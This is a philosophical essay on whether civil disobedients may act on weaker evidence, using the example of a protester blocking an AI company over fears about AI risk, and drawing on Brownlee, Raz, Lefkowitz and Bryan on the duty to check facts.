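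Weltman, in *Must I Accept Prosecution for Civil Disobedience?*, agrees that protesters must answer for what they do but denies that they must answer in court. If a colleague takes over Weltman's class and teaches the students nonsense, the colleague owes him an explanation, but Weltman cannot demand a trial. Defendants may also get little chance to speak in court. Edward Snowden, who leaked secret files about American surveillance, said that if he returned to the United States, he would not be able to defend himself to the public in open court.

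Weltman also argues that Moraro cannot easily require protesters to attend their trials without requiring them to serve their sentences. If they must attend because the law requires it, they must serve their sentences for the same reason. In practice, a defendant who attends her trial cannot leave before sentencing. The state is also a poor judge of complaints against itself, as when it prosecutes Black Lives Matter protesters who accuse it of treating black people unfairly. Ruth is accusing a company, so this last point helps her less unless the government has taken the company's side.

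Weltman suggests that a well-argued manifesto that the public can understand, or a recorded speech in a public square, would count as an answer. For a disputed belief, this could be better than a trial, because Ruth could discuss the evidence about AI without a judge ruling it irrelevant. But she wouldn't have to reply to questions about a manifesto, and she would choose the audience for her speech. If she wants her answer to make up for any of her uncertainty, she should give it to people who know enough to correct her.

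Brownlee (2015), in *Reply to Critics*, comes closest to linking acceptance of punishment to the possibility of error. She treats facing the consequences and trying to start a dialogue as signs of sincere conviction, though she accepts that sincere people can be mistaken. She thinks seeking dialogue also shows that they know they could be wrong and are willing to hear objections. William Smith objects that protesters may show restraint only to win sympathy, and that people sometimes refuse to debate a belief because they are so sure of it. Brownlee thinks dissenters need both the confidence to risk protesting and the modesty to listen.

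A protester can be sincere without being open to argument. The trial judge in *Roberts* thought the men had an "unswerving confidence that they are right", and took this as a reason not to suspend their sentences, since they seemed unlikely to change. Their confidence made their sincerity hard to doubt, but it also suggested that no argument would persuade them. The Court of Appeal found immediate prison manifestly excessive, and said the right sentence would have been a community order with substantial unpaid work.

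Brownlee objects to punishing civil disobedients even when their cause is bad. She calls such punishment "wrong but justifiable" at best, and thinks a judge would owe an apology even to a neo-Nazi who had protested with suitable restraint. But she accepts modest financial penalties that help cover the cost of a protest. These do more to make up for uncertainty than jail does, because other people bear less of the loss if Ruth is wrong.

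### Can an obedient defendant plead not guilty?

Ruth can accept some parts of the legal process but not others. She might let the police arrest her but leave the country before the trial. She might stand trial but plead not guilty. Or she might plead guilty and then appeal her sentence.

It seems Ruth can contest her guilt and still accept punishment, as long as she is honest about what she did and why. The law lets defendants argue their case, so a protester who does so and abides by the result still accepts the legal consequences. *Response to Professor Marshall Cohen* suggests that a civil disobedient may plead that she reasonably believed the law was unconstitutional, but may not rely on a technicality that would require her to lie about what she did or about acting from conscience. By the same reasoning, Ruth could argue that the danger justified her trespass, but she couldn't falsely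 claim that she sat down in the doorway because she felt faint.

There are also reasons to prefer a not-guilty plea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a guilty plea emphasises the protester's self-sacrifice, but that contesting the charge and defending the act may persuade more people. Contesting the charge also gives others a chance to question her belief, but only if the judge lets her discuss it and not just facts such as where she was sitting.

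### The defender who gives himself up

Suppose Owen breaks an engineer's arms so that she cannot work. He phones the police, waits for them, pleads guilty and serves ten years.

Owen has accepted the law's judgment as fully as Ruth has. His ten years are better evidence of sincerity than her two weeks, and he had a stronger reason to check his facts beforehand. A court has reviewed what he did. If these things by themselves lowered the amount of evidence needed, they should lower it even more for Owen than for Ruth. But almost nobody would think that he could act on weaker evidence because he planned to give himself up. If he was wrong, he has broken an innocent woman's arms, and his imprisonment doesn't make her any better off.

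The same is true in simpler cases. McMahan's careless defender killed someone after mistaking a pinch for a deadly attack. Even if he had called the police and confessed at once, his belief would have been just as careless. The prospect of prison might have made him look more closely and notice his mistake, but that would have improved his evidence without changing how much evidence he needed.

Surrendering afterward does not turn an assault into civil disobedience. In *Violent Civil Disobedience and Willingness to Accept Punishment*, Moraro (2007) argues that disobedience can include some violence and remain civil, but not violence aimed at seriously injuring or killing people, because such violence conflicts with the purpose of civil disobedience as communication.

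Surrender can limit harm more in a sit-in than in Owen's case because it can come before all the harm is done. Owen gives himself up after he has broken the engineer's arms, while Ruth's arrest reopens the door she is blocking. In the earlier example, a two-hour blockade with a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a death had a threshold of 0.5. Suppose that Ruth and her friends fix themselves to the building so firmly that the police need a working week to remove them. The 200 workers lose 40 hours each, or 8,000 hours in total. Even if the longer blockade is ten times as likely to work, the threshold rises to about 0.67.

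The trial judge in *Roberts* emphasised how long the protest lasted, saying it would have been a "completely different case" if the men had come down after a few hours. One of them stayed on his lorry for three and a half days. They all stood trial later, but cooperating with the court could not undo the disruption they had already caused to thousands of people's journeys.

Going to jail might also lower the threshold by bringing the protest more attention. If that attention doubled the two-hour blockade's chance of success to 1 in 50, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to about 0.33. But this helps only if the attention wins people over and they don't mistake Ruth's courage for evidence.

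Ruth's surrender can lower the evidence she needs only by limiting the damage if she is wrong. She has to let the police end the blockade before the losses become large or impossible to repair. It also helps if she pays towards the cost, or if she answers informed critics before the next protest and is prepared to cancel it.

The same is true outside protest. Suppose a man on a train sees a stranger fiddling with wires in a bag and holds the stranger's arm until a police officer arrives a minute later. He needs much less evidence than he would to shoot the stranger, partly because he will let go as soon as the officer tells him to. Whether he later goes to jail for it doesn't change how much evidence he needs. Similarly, if Ruth leaves the doorway when the police ask, a mistake of hers does no more harm to the workers if she is never charged than if she goes to jail.

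## Is there a right to disobey for a mistaken cause?

Suppose AI is harmless, and Ruth had read only one alarming article before she sat down in the doorway. Her protest was unjustified, because she helped take two hours from each of 200 people on poor evidence. Many people would still say she had a right to protest. If they are correct, having a right to disobey requires less evidence than being justified in disobeying, and people may have this in mind when they tolerate Ruth but condemn Owen.

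### How can anyone have a right to do wrong?

A right to do wrong sounds contradictory because "I have a right to do this" often means "it isn't wrong for me to do this". *Rights to Do Wrong*, Pomona College class notes on an article by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, resolves this by separating liberties from claims. Ruth has a liberty to sit in the doorway if she has no duty to keep out of it. She has a claim to sit there if other people have a duty not to stop her. Nobody has a liberty to do wrong, but other people may still have a duty to leave a wrongdoer alone.

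Brownlee gives the example of a woman who has a right to smash her own stereo. That right gives other people a reason not to stop her and not to smash it themselves, but it gives her no reason to smash it. Brownlee says rights like this give people "a protected sphere of action in which to act wrongly".

So Ruth can't use her right to disobey, if she has one, to decide whether to protest. That right governs how the police, the courts and the company should treat her, but she still needs a good reason to shut people out of their office. It would also be unfair to compare Ruth's right with Owen's justification and conclude that she may act on less evidence. She has a right to vote on a whim, but that right doesn't settle how carefully she should vote.

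Philosophers disagree about why anyone should have a right to do wrong. One suggestion, in the Pomona notes, is that making the right choice is worth less if the wrong one was never possible. Jorgensen (2017), in *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong*, replies that people can make morally significant choices without such a right, because some permissible acts are better than others. Someone with £100 to spare may spend it on a hat, for example, but giving it to a hospital is better. Jorgensen (who wrote about Dahlia and the dignitary under the name Bolinger) thinks we believe in rights to do wrong because we are cautious, since wrongly stopping someone is often a worse mistake than wrongly leaving them alone.

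### Raz on liberal states

Rawls recognised a right to civil disobedience only when the disobedience is justified, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Such a right would not protect Ruth if she acted on her one alarming article. Joseph Raz thought that a genuine right must also cover people who ought not to exercise it. Anyone who believes in a right to civil disobedience must therefore accept that people may disobey for causes they themselves oppose.

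Raz concluded that there is no general right to civil disobedience in a liberal state. Everyone has a moral right to take part in politics, and if an illiberal government refuses to recognise part of that right, people may exercise it anyway. Suppose a government bans public meetings about AI, and Ruth holds one in her kitchen. She has a right to hold it however bad her evidence is, because people with poorly supported opinions are also entitled to meet. But a liberal state already lets her hold meetings, march, publish and vote. Since the law protects her right to take part in politics, that right doesn't also entitle her to break the law.

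Raz accepted that particular acts of disobedience could be justified in a liberal state. But on his view Ruth would have to justify hers in full, and she could not appeal to a right to make up for weak evidence.

One objection is that a real state can be liberal in some ways and illiberal in others. For example, it might allow everyone to speak while a few newspaper owners decide who is heard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Bertrand Russell's complaint that the people who control the media rarely give unpopular opinions a hearing unless supporters of those opinions do something sensational. But even if Russell was right, his complaint gives Ruth a reason to do enough to attract a photographer, which is far less than closing every entrance for a month.

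### Lefkowitz on losing by bad luck

In *On a Moral Right to Civil Disobedience*, Lefkowitz (2007) argues that people have a right to disobey even in a liberal democracy that has a good claim to their obedience. Pizzato (2018) reconstructs the argument in detail in *Civil Disobedience and the Duty to Obey the Law*.

The argument begins with a case for obeying the law. Everyone has a duty to protect other people's basic rights, such as the right not to be injured through someone's carelessness. Nobody can do this alone, so people need laws and courts, and each person has a duty to contribute to them. Even reasonable people will disagree about what the laws should be, because their different experiences lead them to weigh evidence and values differently. A majority vote gives everyone's judgment equal weight, so someone who ignores the result treats her own judgment as worth more than her neighbours'.

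But every vote has to take place on a particular day. Suppose a referendum on compulsory safety tests for AI fails by 51% to 49%. The campaign for testing ran out of money a week early, and a royal wedding pushed its best argument off the front pages. Supporters of testing can reasonably say that they would have won with another month or a bigger budget. They may also accept that the country had to decide without waiting for them.

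Lefkowitz thinks people who lose a vote are entitled to carry on the argument afterward. In his view, the right to political participation, best understood, reduces the role of luck in which opinions become popular, as far as the state can do this and still function. Disobedience helps because it can attract attention that the losers could not afford to buy. He therefore thinks citizens have a duty that they can meet either by obeying the law or by disobeying it publicly.

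According to Pizzato, public disobedience must communicate an objection without coercing anyone, and its aim must be reasonable. It may involve violence, since smashing a public statue as a symbol might coerce nobody. Protesters must also accept the legal penalties. They have a claim against punishment, but Lefkowitz uses "punishment" only for treatment that condemns them for having protested in this way. The state may still fine or even jail them, as long as it expresses no such condemnation, much as a library fines someone who returns a book late.

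This theory does set a lower standard of evidence. Ruth must sincerely and reasonably believe that her aim would make the law more just, but a reasonable belief can be false. She doesn't have to show that catastrophe is likely. Since informed people disagree about AI, a demand for safety tests would almost certainly qualify, and the company's supporters could disobey on the same terms if they lost. But the right doesn't cover coercion. It protects Ruth if she blocks one entrance out of six and holds up a placard, but not if she and two hundred others try to force the company to stop.

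Protest also depends on luck, which weakens the argument about luck. Protesters get more attention if they are free on weekdays, if their employers don't mind an arrest, and if they happen to block a road on a day with little other news. A right to disobey may give a neglected group another chance to be heard, but it may also give one to the best-organised group, which has already had more chances than others. And not everyone who loses a vote can blame bad luck. If 95% of voters reject a proposal after ten years of debate, another month of debate would probably not have saved it.

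Pizzato finds a different gap in Lefkowitz's argument. He accepts that public disobedience helps people to participate in politics, but says this doesn't explain why the duty to obey the law isn't a reason to reject the right. He considers two repairs. Lefkowitz could argue that public disobedience is itself a way of meeting the duty to obey, but Pizzato thinks this is only sometimes true, which isn't enough for a general right. Or Lefkowitz could argue that the value of public disobedience always outweighs the value of obeying, but he would have to defend that principle against its rivals. Without that principle, Ruth's protest would have to be valuable enough to outweigh the law on each occasion. Somebody would then have to ask how good her evidence is, and she would need a justification again.

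### Brownlee on conviction

Brownlee defends a moral right to suitably restrained civil disobedience that doesn't depend on votes, the person's cause or the kind of state they live in. People are reasoning and feeling beings who can form deep commitments, and she thinks society puts too much pressure on them if it requires them always to put the law ahead of those commitments.

Brownlee counts a strong opinion as a conviction only if the person who holds it meets four conditions. Her judgments, motives and conduct must be consistent, so someone who campaigns against blood sports but goes fox hunting at weekends doesn't qualify. She must judge other people by the standards she applies to herself. She must not evade the consequences of her conviction when they become inconvenient. And she must try to discuss it with others, which includes listening to them.

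Some critics doubt that a sincere person has to meet all four conditions. Thomas Hill imagines a Thomas More who opposed Henry VIII's claim to head the Church of England but kept quiet and died naturally. The objection is that this More's conviction was surely sincere. Brownlee replies that he was more committed to his family than to his belief about the Church. She says a More stranded alone on a desert island can have sincere convictions if he would have defended them given the chance. She now thinks that non-evasion follows from consistency, and that the effort at dialogue follows from judging everyone by the same standard. For example, if someone thinks it wrong to feed Smarties to a baby but watches a parent do it and says nothing, their judgment has no practical force.

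Christopher Cowley raises the harder case of Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. She was surely not open to the possibility that segregation was right. Brownlee answers that a conscientious Parks would still have tried to understand her opponents' fears and upbringing. Brownlee may be right, but Parks could have understood her opponents without doubting herself. She didn't need to doubt her view, because she knew from her own life what segregation did to people. Ruth has no such experience of future AI, so she needs to consider whether her opponents are right as well as why they disagree.

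Brownlee writes in *Conscience and Conviction*, in a passage Bryan quotes, that convictions must meet "minimal standards of intelligibility, internal coherence, and evidential satisfactoriness". She doesn't say exactly what these standards involve, but she does say that a conscientious person's factual assumptions must be credible, though the person's moral judgments may be wrong. Ruth would probably meet these standards if she could name a few serious researchers who share her fear, but the man who believed his postman was a murderer because of a dream would not.

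The conditions test Ruth less thoroughly than they seem to. In her reply to critics, Brownlee separates moral convictions from factual ones. We can believe that the Earth is round without thinking that people who disagree are doing wrong, or feeling any need to argue with them. So the requirements to judge everyone alike and to seek dialogue apply only to moral convictions. The engineers share Ruth's moral conviction that nobody should gamble with everyone's lives, but they deny that they are gambling. Ruth could therefore meet all four conditions for that conviction while hardly examining whether the engineers are gambling. In practice, an honest discussion of whether the company is acting wrongly would soon turn to whether AI is dangerous, but Brownlee's theory requires only that the danger be credible.

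Daniel Weinstock thinks Brownlee gives protesters too much latitude. He argues that well-functioning democracies are valuable and fragile, and that people who break a democracy's laws merely because they disagree with them are self-indulgent. He would allow disobedience against gross injustice, or as a last resort to raise an issue that legislators are not considering at all. Brownlee replies that whether protest weakens democracies is an empirical question. Established ones tend to last, and tolerating some disobedience may release tensions that would otherwise lead to something worse. She also denies that protesters are trying to take over the legislature's job, and calls them gadflies. That describes Ruth with her placard fairly, but two hundred people who shut a company for a month are doing much more than provoking debate.

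### Can sincerity protect any cause?

Brownlee extends the right to disobey even to a restrained neo-Nazi, but not to a state that adopts a neo-Nazi policy. She thinks that the policy would do far more damage, that a state has no feelings or convictions to express, and that people must be more restrained the closer they are to power.

Tine Hindkjær Madsen argues that a right to disobey cannot rest purely on what the protester believes. It has to come from some value, and that value and others of similar weight also limit it. For example, if the right comes from the value of autonomy, it does not cover disobedience that violates other people's autonomy. Madsen adds that civil disobedience is supposed to promote justice, so it would be odd to have a right to use it for a grossly unjust cause.

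Brownlee could accept part of this, because she already restricts the methods that protesters may use. But a neo-Nazi who sits quietly in a doorway interferes with the autonomy of the people inside no more than Ruth does. The remaining disagreement is over whether the right should also depend on what he would do to people if he won. If it should, Madsen's argument excludes him but not Ruth, because she doesn't want to oppress anyone. Her possible mistake is about computers, and a limit on unjust aims doesn't exclude people for being wrong about the facts.

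Bryan is more concerned with mistakes about the facts. His examples are the protests against public health rules during the Covid-19 pandemic, some of whose participants believed that the pandemic was a hoax. One Canadian campaigner refused to give his vaccination details in a coffee shop and compared himself to Rosa Parks. If such beliefs fail Brownlee's minimal standards of evidence, they are not convictions, so on her account the people acting on them are not engaged in civil disobedience. Bryan finds this very strange, since the protesters say they are engaged in it and their actions fit most definitions. It is more natural to say that their civil disobedience was unjustified, or that they had no right to it, because calling it something else misdescribes what they did wrong.

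What counts as a conviction determines who gets protection. If a protester loses her right when her evidence falls below a minimum, someone has to set the minimum, and that will often be an official of the government she is protesting against. A minister who thinks fears about AI are science fiction could declare that Ruth has anxieties rather than convictions. A very low minimum reduces this danger but also protects people who have checked almost nothing.

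Bryan's other objection is that Brownlee gives conviction too much weight. If every genuine conviction brings a right to disobey, whatever else is at stake, it is hard to see how any political authority could be secure. He also points out that protesters rely on factual beliefs as well as deep moral commitments. The factual beliefs may be controversial, but people can investigate them in a way they can't investigate a religious faith. Asking Ruth to find out more about AI is therefore much less insulting than asking a pacifist to reconsider killing. Bryan would treat care over the facts as a separate obligation to other people, rather than as part of the definition of conviction.

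Brownlee has a partial answer, because she distinguishes having a right to disobey from being justified in disobeying. She can say that the coffee-shop campaigner acted badly but still deserved some tolerance. But this does not answer Bryan's point about other people's interests. If a baseless protest costs strangers £4 million, they may wonder why the protester's sincerity should count for so much more than their money.

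### Swapping the causes

Raz observes that a right must cover causes one opposes. This suggests testing whether the theory would still seem acceptable if someone used Ruth's methods for the opposite cause.

In the dispute over abortion, one woman might sit in front of a clinic because she believes abortion is killing. Another, in a country that bans abortion, might hand out abortion pills in a public square and wait for the police. They may agree about every medical fact. Lefkowitz's theory could protect either woman's public message if her aim is reasonable, but it would not let the first woman stop patients from entering the clinic, because that is coercion. The second woman's case is awkward because the pills have an effect even if nobody listens to her. Madsen's limit seems to rule out blocking the clinic, since that violates the patients' autonomy. But the first woman would say that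 she is protecting a life, which is surely a value of similar weight. We would have to settle the question she is protesting about before we could apply the limit.

Brownlee looks at how people behave, which sometimes gives a clear result. She thinks a religious doctor who quietly refuses to perform abortions for rape victims is probably being self-indulgent, because he avoids discussing his view with anyone. A doctor who refused openly and answered critics would have a better claim, as would one who openly performed illegal abortions.

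The dispute over genetically modified crops is mainly about facts. Suppose a farmer blocks the gate of a research station because she fears that its wheat will contaminate her fields, and a scientist plants a banned rice in public because she thinks it would save children from going blind. Both want to protect people, so a limit on unjust aims excludes neither. If each can cite some credible research, both have convictions in Brownlee's sense, though one of them may be badly wrong. This is probably the closest of these cases to AI. Bryan's point about investigation is also strongest here, because the farmer and the scientist could each learn something by reading the other's sources.

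The pandemic adds a further difficulty because, as Bryan notes, many of the early protests broke emergency limits on the size of gatherings. A protester who thought the virus was a hoax also thought that a crowd was harmless, but if she was wrong, the crowd could spread the disease to people who had never heard of her cause. Health workers who protested about unsafe workplaces, however, had good reason to keep their distance from one another. A rule could protect both groups' right to display placards and still forbid crowds, because the danger of a crowd depends on the virus, not on what its members believe.

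The same distinction applies to protests about AI. If Ruth may block one door for a morning, so may her former cellmate, who wants AI to go faster. An official can allow both protests without deciding who is right about the future, as long as neither does much damage. If the protesters start padlocking fire exits, the official has to consider the danger to the people inside.

### Why does no such right protect Owen?

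Owen could meet Brownlee's conditions for conviction by being consistent, holding everyone to the same standard, debating his critics for a year and giving himself up afterwards. Yet almost nobody thinks he has a right to break an engineer's arms because of a mistaken belief.

Jorgensen's point about caution explains part of the difference. Suppose that leaving a mistaken sit-in alone costs the workers 400 hours, while stopping one that was right costs the public a useful warning worth 10,000 hours. The police should then leave Ruth alone unless they are at least 96% sure that she is wrong, since 10,000 / 10,400 is about 0.96. Now suppose that a mistaken attack does harm equal to 20,000 hours, and that stopping a correct one again loses 10,000. The police should stop Owen if they think there is even a one in three chance that he is wrong. (All these figures are invented.)

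But caution alone can't be the answer. If it were, a large enough stake would outweigh every other consideration, as it does in the threshold formula, and the police would have to stand aside even if they were nearly certain that Owen was wrong.

The engineer's own claim not to be attacked is a stronger reason to deny that Owen had a right to attack her. *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?* (2021) accepts that people have a claim against interference when they do things that are permissible but reflect badly on them, but denies that this claim covers violating other people's rights. It cites William Galston, who made the same objection to Waldron. If Owen had a right to attack on a mistaken belief, other people would have a duty not to stop him. The engineer would presumably have that duty too, and would have to let him break her arms. That can't be correct, because an innocent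 person may defend herself even against an attacker whose evidence was good.

Taken strictly, though, this answer also removes most of Ruth's protection. If nobody can have a right to violate any right of another person, she may hold up her placard on the pavement but must stay out of the company's doorway, where she has no permission to sit. Brownlee and Lefkowitz need a weaker principle, on which a protester's interest in being heard can outweigh a small claim, such as the company's to its doorway, but not a large one, such as the engineer's to her arms.

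The protection for Ruth's sit-in depends on her political standing as well as on how little harm she does. Suppose a student sits in the same doorway for the same two hours to win a bet. He does as much harm as Ruth, but the police have no special reason to be patient with him. Ruth's protest gets more protection because she is taking part in an argument about how people should live together, and a free society has good reason to hear even bad contributions to it.

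Political standing isn't enough either. Suppose Owen loses the referendum on AI testing by one vote because of the royal wedding. He then announces his attack in advance, explains it in a well-argued pamphlet and breaks the engineer's arms as a message to the public. His grievance is at least as political as Ruth's, but it still gives him no right to touch the engineer. Being a citizen entitles him to other people's attention and perhaps a little of their time, but not to the use of their bodies.

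Brownlee considers several ways to stop respect for autonomy from extending to murder. Autonomy might have value only when people choose valuable acts, or only when they leave other people's autonomy intact. Or it might have some value even in a murder, but far too little to outweigh the victim's death. She doesn't choose between them. The last fits protest best, because it lets the protection shrink as the harm grows. Ruth could then have a right to block one door for a morning even if her evidence is poor. If she and her friends close every entrance for a month, the workers' claims become much stronger, and her right to be heard no longer protects the blockade. She would need to show that it was justified, and one alarming article would not be enough.

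## What checking do disobedients owe the people they burden?

If one alarming article is too little, Ruth should have read more before she sat down in the doorway, but most theories of civil disobedience hardly address how much. Bryan observes that theorists judge protesters mainly by the justice of their cause and their conduct during and after the protest. Rawls wanted a protester's claim to be a sincere and considered opinion, but Bryan takes this to exclude opportunists, not sincere people who have their facts wrong. Philosophers who write about voting and public debate are stricter. They disagree about how much citizens should know, but broadly agree that people should take some care over their beliefs before they act politically. Bryan argues that this applies even more strongly to disobedience.

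### Why protesters owe this to other people

Ruth has to justify this particular blockade to the workers it shuts out, because she has no institution's authority behind her, as a council does when it closes a road for repairs. Bryan sets a demanding standard, since the justification must be one that nobody could reasonably object to. The workers don't have to agree, because some may object for bad reasons.

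A good cause is not enough to meet this standard. Protesters can still wrong people if they do much more harm than they need to, or if most of the harm falls on the least advantaged. Bryan adds that they can wrong people by being careless about the facts. He concludes that people planning civil disobedience must take reasonable steps to minimise the risk that the claim behind their protest is mistaken. Unless something outweighs this duty, imposing serious burdens without meeting it is wrong because it disrespects the people who bear them.

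A crane operator who swings a load over a busy street without checking the chain wrongs the people below, even if the chain holds. Similarly, the workers could fairly complain about a careless protest even if AI turned out to be as dangerous as the protesters said.

Ruth meets this duty if she checks carefully before the protest, even if she turns out to be wrong about AI. Bryan defines the duty this way partly to leave room for reasonable disagreement among citizens, and for the possibility that people have a right to disobey for a mistaken cause. Checking is therefore only one of several conditions for a justified protest. If Ruth studied AI for a year and concluded that the chance of disaster was one in a trillion, she would have met the duty but would have no good reason to shut anyone out of their office.

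Even if Ruth has checked carefully, an engineer may still object that she is wrong, and have good evidence for it. Ruth can show what she read and whom she asked, but that only answers the complaint that she didn't care whether she was wrong. If the engineer's objection counts as reasonable, Bryan's standard rules out nearly every protest about a disputed threat. It seems more plausible that people who live together have to put up with some of one another's honest mistakes, as long as the people who make them were careful and the burden is small.

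### Reasonable steps

Bryan describes what careful protesters would do in a society where good information is fairly easy to find:

- They check their factual claims with trustworthy media, eyewitnesses or experts.
- They discuss the issue with other people, ideally people with a range of views. This might include public debate or putting questions to officials.
- On technical subjects, they look for experts whom others in the field respect, and trust their guidance. But they don't ignore dissenters within the field, especially when the issue is highly contentious.
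- They recognise which conclusions the evidence can support and which it can't, and look for a sound argument for their own.
- They treat other people as sources of knowledge and take seriously what those people report from their own experience.

Bryan doesn't think this is especially demanding. Ruth would have to spend some evenings reading and have a few uncomfortable conversations, but she wouldn't have to become an AI researcher.

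The duty to check is stricter when the protest burdens other people more. It is also stricter for protesters who have a roughly equal say in politics, live under just institutions and have good sources of information. Bryan gives no formula, but a rough calculation shows why the size of the burden matters. Suppose Ruth could spend a weekend, or 16 hours, looking for mistakes in her case, with a 1 in 20 chance of finding one serious enough to make her call off the protest. If the blockade would take 400 hours from the workers, her weekend saves them 20 hours on average, so it is only just worth the effort. If the blockade would keep 200 people out for a month, at 160 working hours each, they would lose 32,000 hours. Her weekend then saves them 1,600 hours on average, and she should probably check for much longer.

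The 1 in 20 figure has to be a fair estimate, because a duty to other people would be worth little if a protester could escape it just by feeling certain.

Bryan does not discuss defensive force, but the same reasoning applies to it. A mistaken assault would harm the engineer far more than a lost morning would, so Owen would have to check far more than Ruth. This supports the lower-warrant claim if "less warrant" means less checking. But the difference comes from the size of the burden, not from leniency towards civil disobedience. Someone who planned to block a hospital entrance for a week would have to check more than someone who grabbed a stranger's arm on a train.

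### When there is little time or information

The steps on Bryan's list are sometimes too burdensome or impossible. He thinks oppression and urgency can both reduce what protesters owe, though only oppression can cancel the duty.

In Hong Kong, police have raided independent news organisations and arrested journalists, many outlets have closed, and state-owned media give little space to stories that reflect badly on the government. A protester there has few reliable sources for checking her claims. Oppression can also stop people from developing the ability to check, as when some American states before the Civil War made it illegal to teach black people to read. In severe cases like these, Bryan thinks the duty to check no longer applies, because everyone's interest in being able to resist grave injustice outweighs other people's interest in not being burdened by unchecked protest. In milder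 cases, protesters should still do what checking they can without undue hardship. They may also need to check less, because they can draw on their own experience. For example, a woman whom the police have beaten without cause doesn't need an expert to confirm that they treated her unjustly.

Urgency weakens the duty to check but doesn't remove it. If a government is about to start an unjust war, protesters may have only a few days and incomplete information, but they are still responsible for whatever they could easily have checked earlier. In Bryan's example, people protest against a supposedly fraudulent election although they could have established well in advance that the voting procedures were sound. The fact that the result came out only the night before doesn't excuse their failure to check those procedures.

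Edward Snowden had a better excuse for not discussing his plan widely, since doing so would have given it away. He was in danger of being caught while he gathered the files, and the public had a pressing interest in learning about the surveillance. He also had specialist knowledge of the programs he exposed, and Bryan thinks the lack of discussion didn't undermine Snowden's justification.

Climate protesters often say that governments must act now. Bryan accepts that time is short, but he denies that this excuses the protesters from checking, because they have had years to read the science. He makes an exception for protests about particular new developments, which may leave people little time to investigate.

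The same distinction applies to AI. Someone who believes Christiano's warning about the next three years has plenty of time to read his critics. But suppose Ruth hears on Tuesday that the company will release a model on Friday without a safety test it promised. She may not be able to find out by Friday what the test would have shown. She can still ask the company whether it has dropped the test, and she could have looked into the dangers of such models months ago.

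Both of these exceptions apply to people resisting serious injustice, and anyone who fears a catastrophe will think they apply to her. If a sense of urgency were enough, the most frightened protesters would have the least duty to check. A better test is whether a lack of time or information actually prevented them from checking. An outsider can judge this without first deciding whether AI is dangerous.

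### Can one person check for the rest?

If all two hundred people who join Ruth spent a weekend checking the same facts, they would use 3,200 hours on a job one of them could do in 16. Bryan allows groups to divide this work. A group with formal procedures might elect delegates to study the issue and decide how to act, while the other members monitor them. Those members may then join the protest without having checked its claims themselves, but they keep some responsibility and must be ready to challenge the group's decisions or leave.

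A loose movement can also rely on different members for different subjects. Bryan thinks everyone else then keeps more of the responsibility, because the movement has no procedures for choosing or supervising those members. He leaves open whether every member must meet the duty, and whether people should refuse to protest beside someone they think has not met it. In his view, the number of careless participants that would make a protest unjustified depends on their roles, the burden on others and the justice of the cause.

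Dividing the work saves time, but if Ruth misreads a key report, two hundred people will repeat her mistake, and their agreement may make each of them more confident. Bryan accepts that people sometimes reason worse in groups. A group that formed because its members already feared AI is particularly likely to miss reasons to think they are wrong, so it would do well to ask an informed sceptic to read its leaflets before printing them.

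### Does the duty ask too much, or silence useful dissent?

Protesters already risk arrest, fines and abuse. Expecting them to do research as well may seem unreasonable, or even insulting, particularly when they live under unjust conditions. Bryan replies that the duty requires only reasonable steps, that it is less demanding for people in worse conditions, and that most of these steps would help a campaign anyway. Some protesters do far more than he would require. The Movement for Black Lives, a coalition of American racial justice groups, published policies that he considers more detailed and better supported than most political parties' manifestos. He adds that the worst-off also have an interest in not being burdened by careless protests. Protests by people who thought Covid-19 was a hoax, for example, significantly affected public health.

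This reply works well for ordinary facts but is less convincing for AI, because a newcomer might spend weeks just finding out why the experts disagree. Requiring Ruth to settle their dispute would be too demanding. It is more reasonable to require only that she find out what the dispute is about and make sure her claim takes it into account.

Bryan also considers the objection that a careless protest may still do some good. Ruth's one article might be nonsense, but her blockade might prompt a journalist to look into the company and discover a real danger. He answers that the duty excludes only claims that have had hardly any scrutiny, not all false or unpopular ones, so public debate would lose little. He also doubts that debate benefits from every view, however incoherent.

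The journalist's discovery wouldn't justify Ruth's carelessness anyway. A burglar who smells gas may save the whole street, but that is no reason to tolerate burglary. Even careful dissent doesn't always improve a debate. In *Epistemic Arrogance and the Value of Political Dissent* (2018), Michael Lynch argues that the benefits of dissent depend on the circumstances, and that arrogance in a dissenter's community can make people unreceptive. Ruth could do everything Bryan asks and still find that nobody at the company listens.

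No full reply to Bryan seems to have been published, but Lai (2024), in *Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons*, applies Bryan's duty to another problem. Protesters who chain themselves to a gate or a railway line leave others to choose between halting their own activity and injuring the protesters. This can amount to what the philosopher Simon Keller calls moral blackmail. In one of Keller's cases, a man who wants a holiday leaves his dog on the doorstep of a woman who has refused to look after it, knowing that she thinks it would be wrong to let a dog die.

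Lai argues that pressuring people into doing what they already ought to do isn't moral blackmail. He assumes that a mining company should stop exporting coal, so activists who lock themselves to its railway line only give it a further reason to stop. They must also not endanger anyone else, and their cause must be important enough to justify the disruption.

Drivers stuck behind a climate protest are in a different position, because they can't stop coal exports. Lai suggests that they may still have a duty to listen to a protest made in good faith and to do something about the injustice, for example when they vote. If so, the protesters are adding to a reason the drivers already have. But he draws on Bryan to argue that this duty may not arise if the protesters were careless about the facts, in which case the protesters are blackmailing the drivers. He leaves the matter partly open, since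 Madsen has argued that even arrogant dissenters may improve how people in a democracy think.

On this view, checking improves Ruth's standing with passers-by more than with the company. If she has checked carefully, the people she delays may owe her a hearing even if she is wrong. But whether the company ought to stop its work depends on how dangerous the work is, not on how carefully she has checked. If the work is harmless, her blockade may still be moral blackmail.

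### Which experts, when the experts disagree?

Bryan's advice about experts is easiest to follow when most of them agree. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012) argues that citizens who can't assess the science can still judge whether trustworthy scientists have reached a consensus. It finds that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can do this easily for climate change. If Ruth tried the same with AI, she would find Christiano warning of a takeover, METR calling the risk from the July models low, and Kapoor and his colleagues doubting that superintelligence would transform the world as quickly as others expect. Bryan does not say what protesters owe when a field is this divided. The answers below extend his account, and he might not accept them.

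Ruth first has to decide who counts as a respected expert. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman distinguishes real experts from people who merely have a reputation for expertise. In his strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to use them to answer new questions. In a weaker sense, an expert may thoroughly know the evidence and other researchers' views of it, yet still be largely wrong about the subject.

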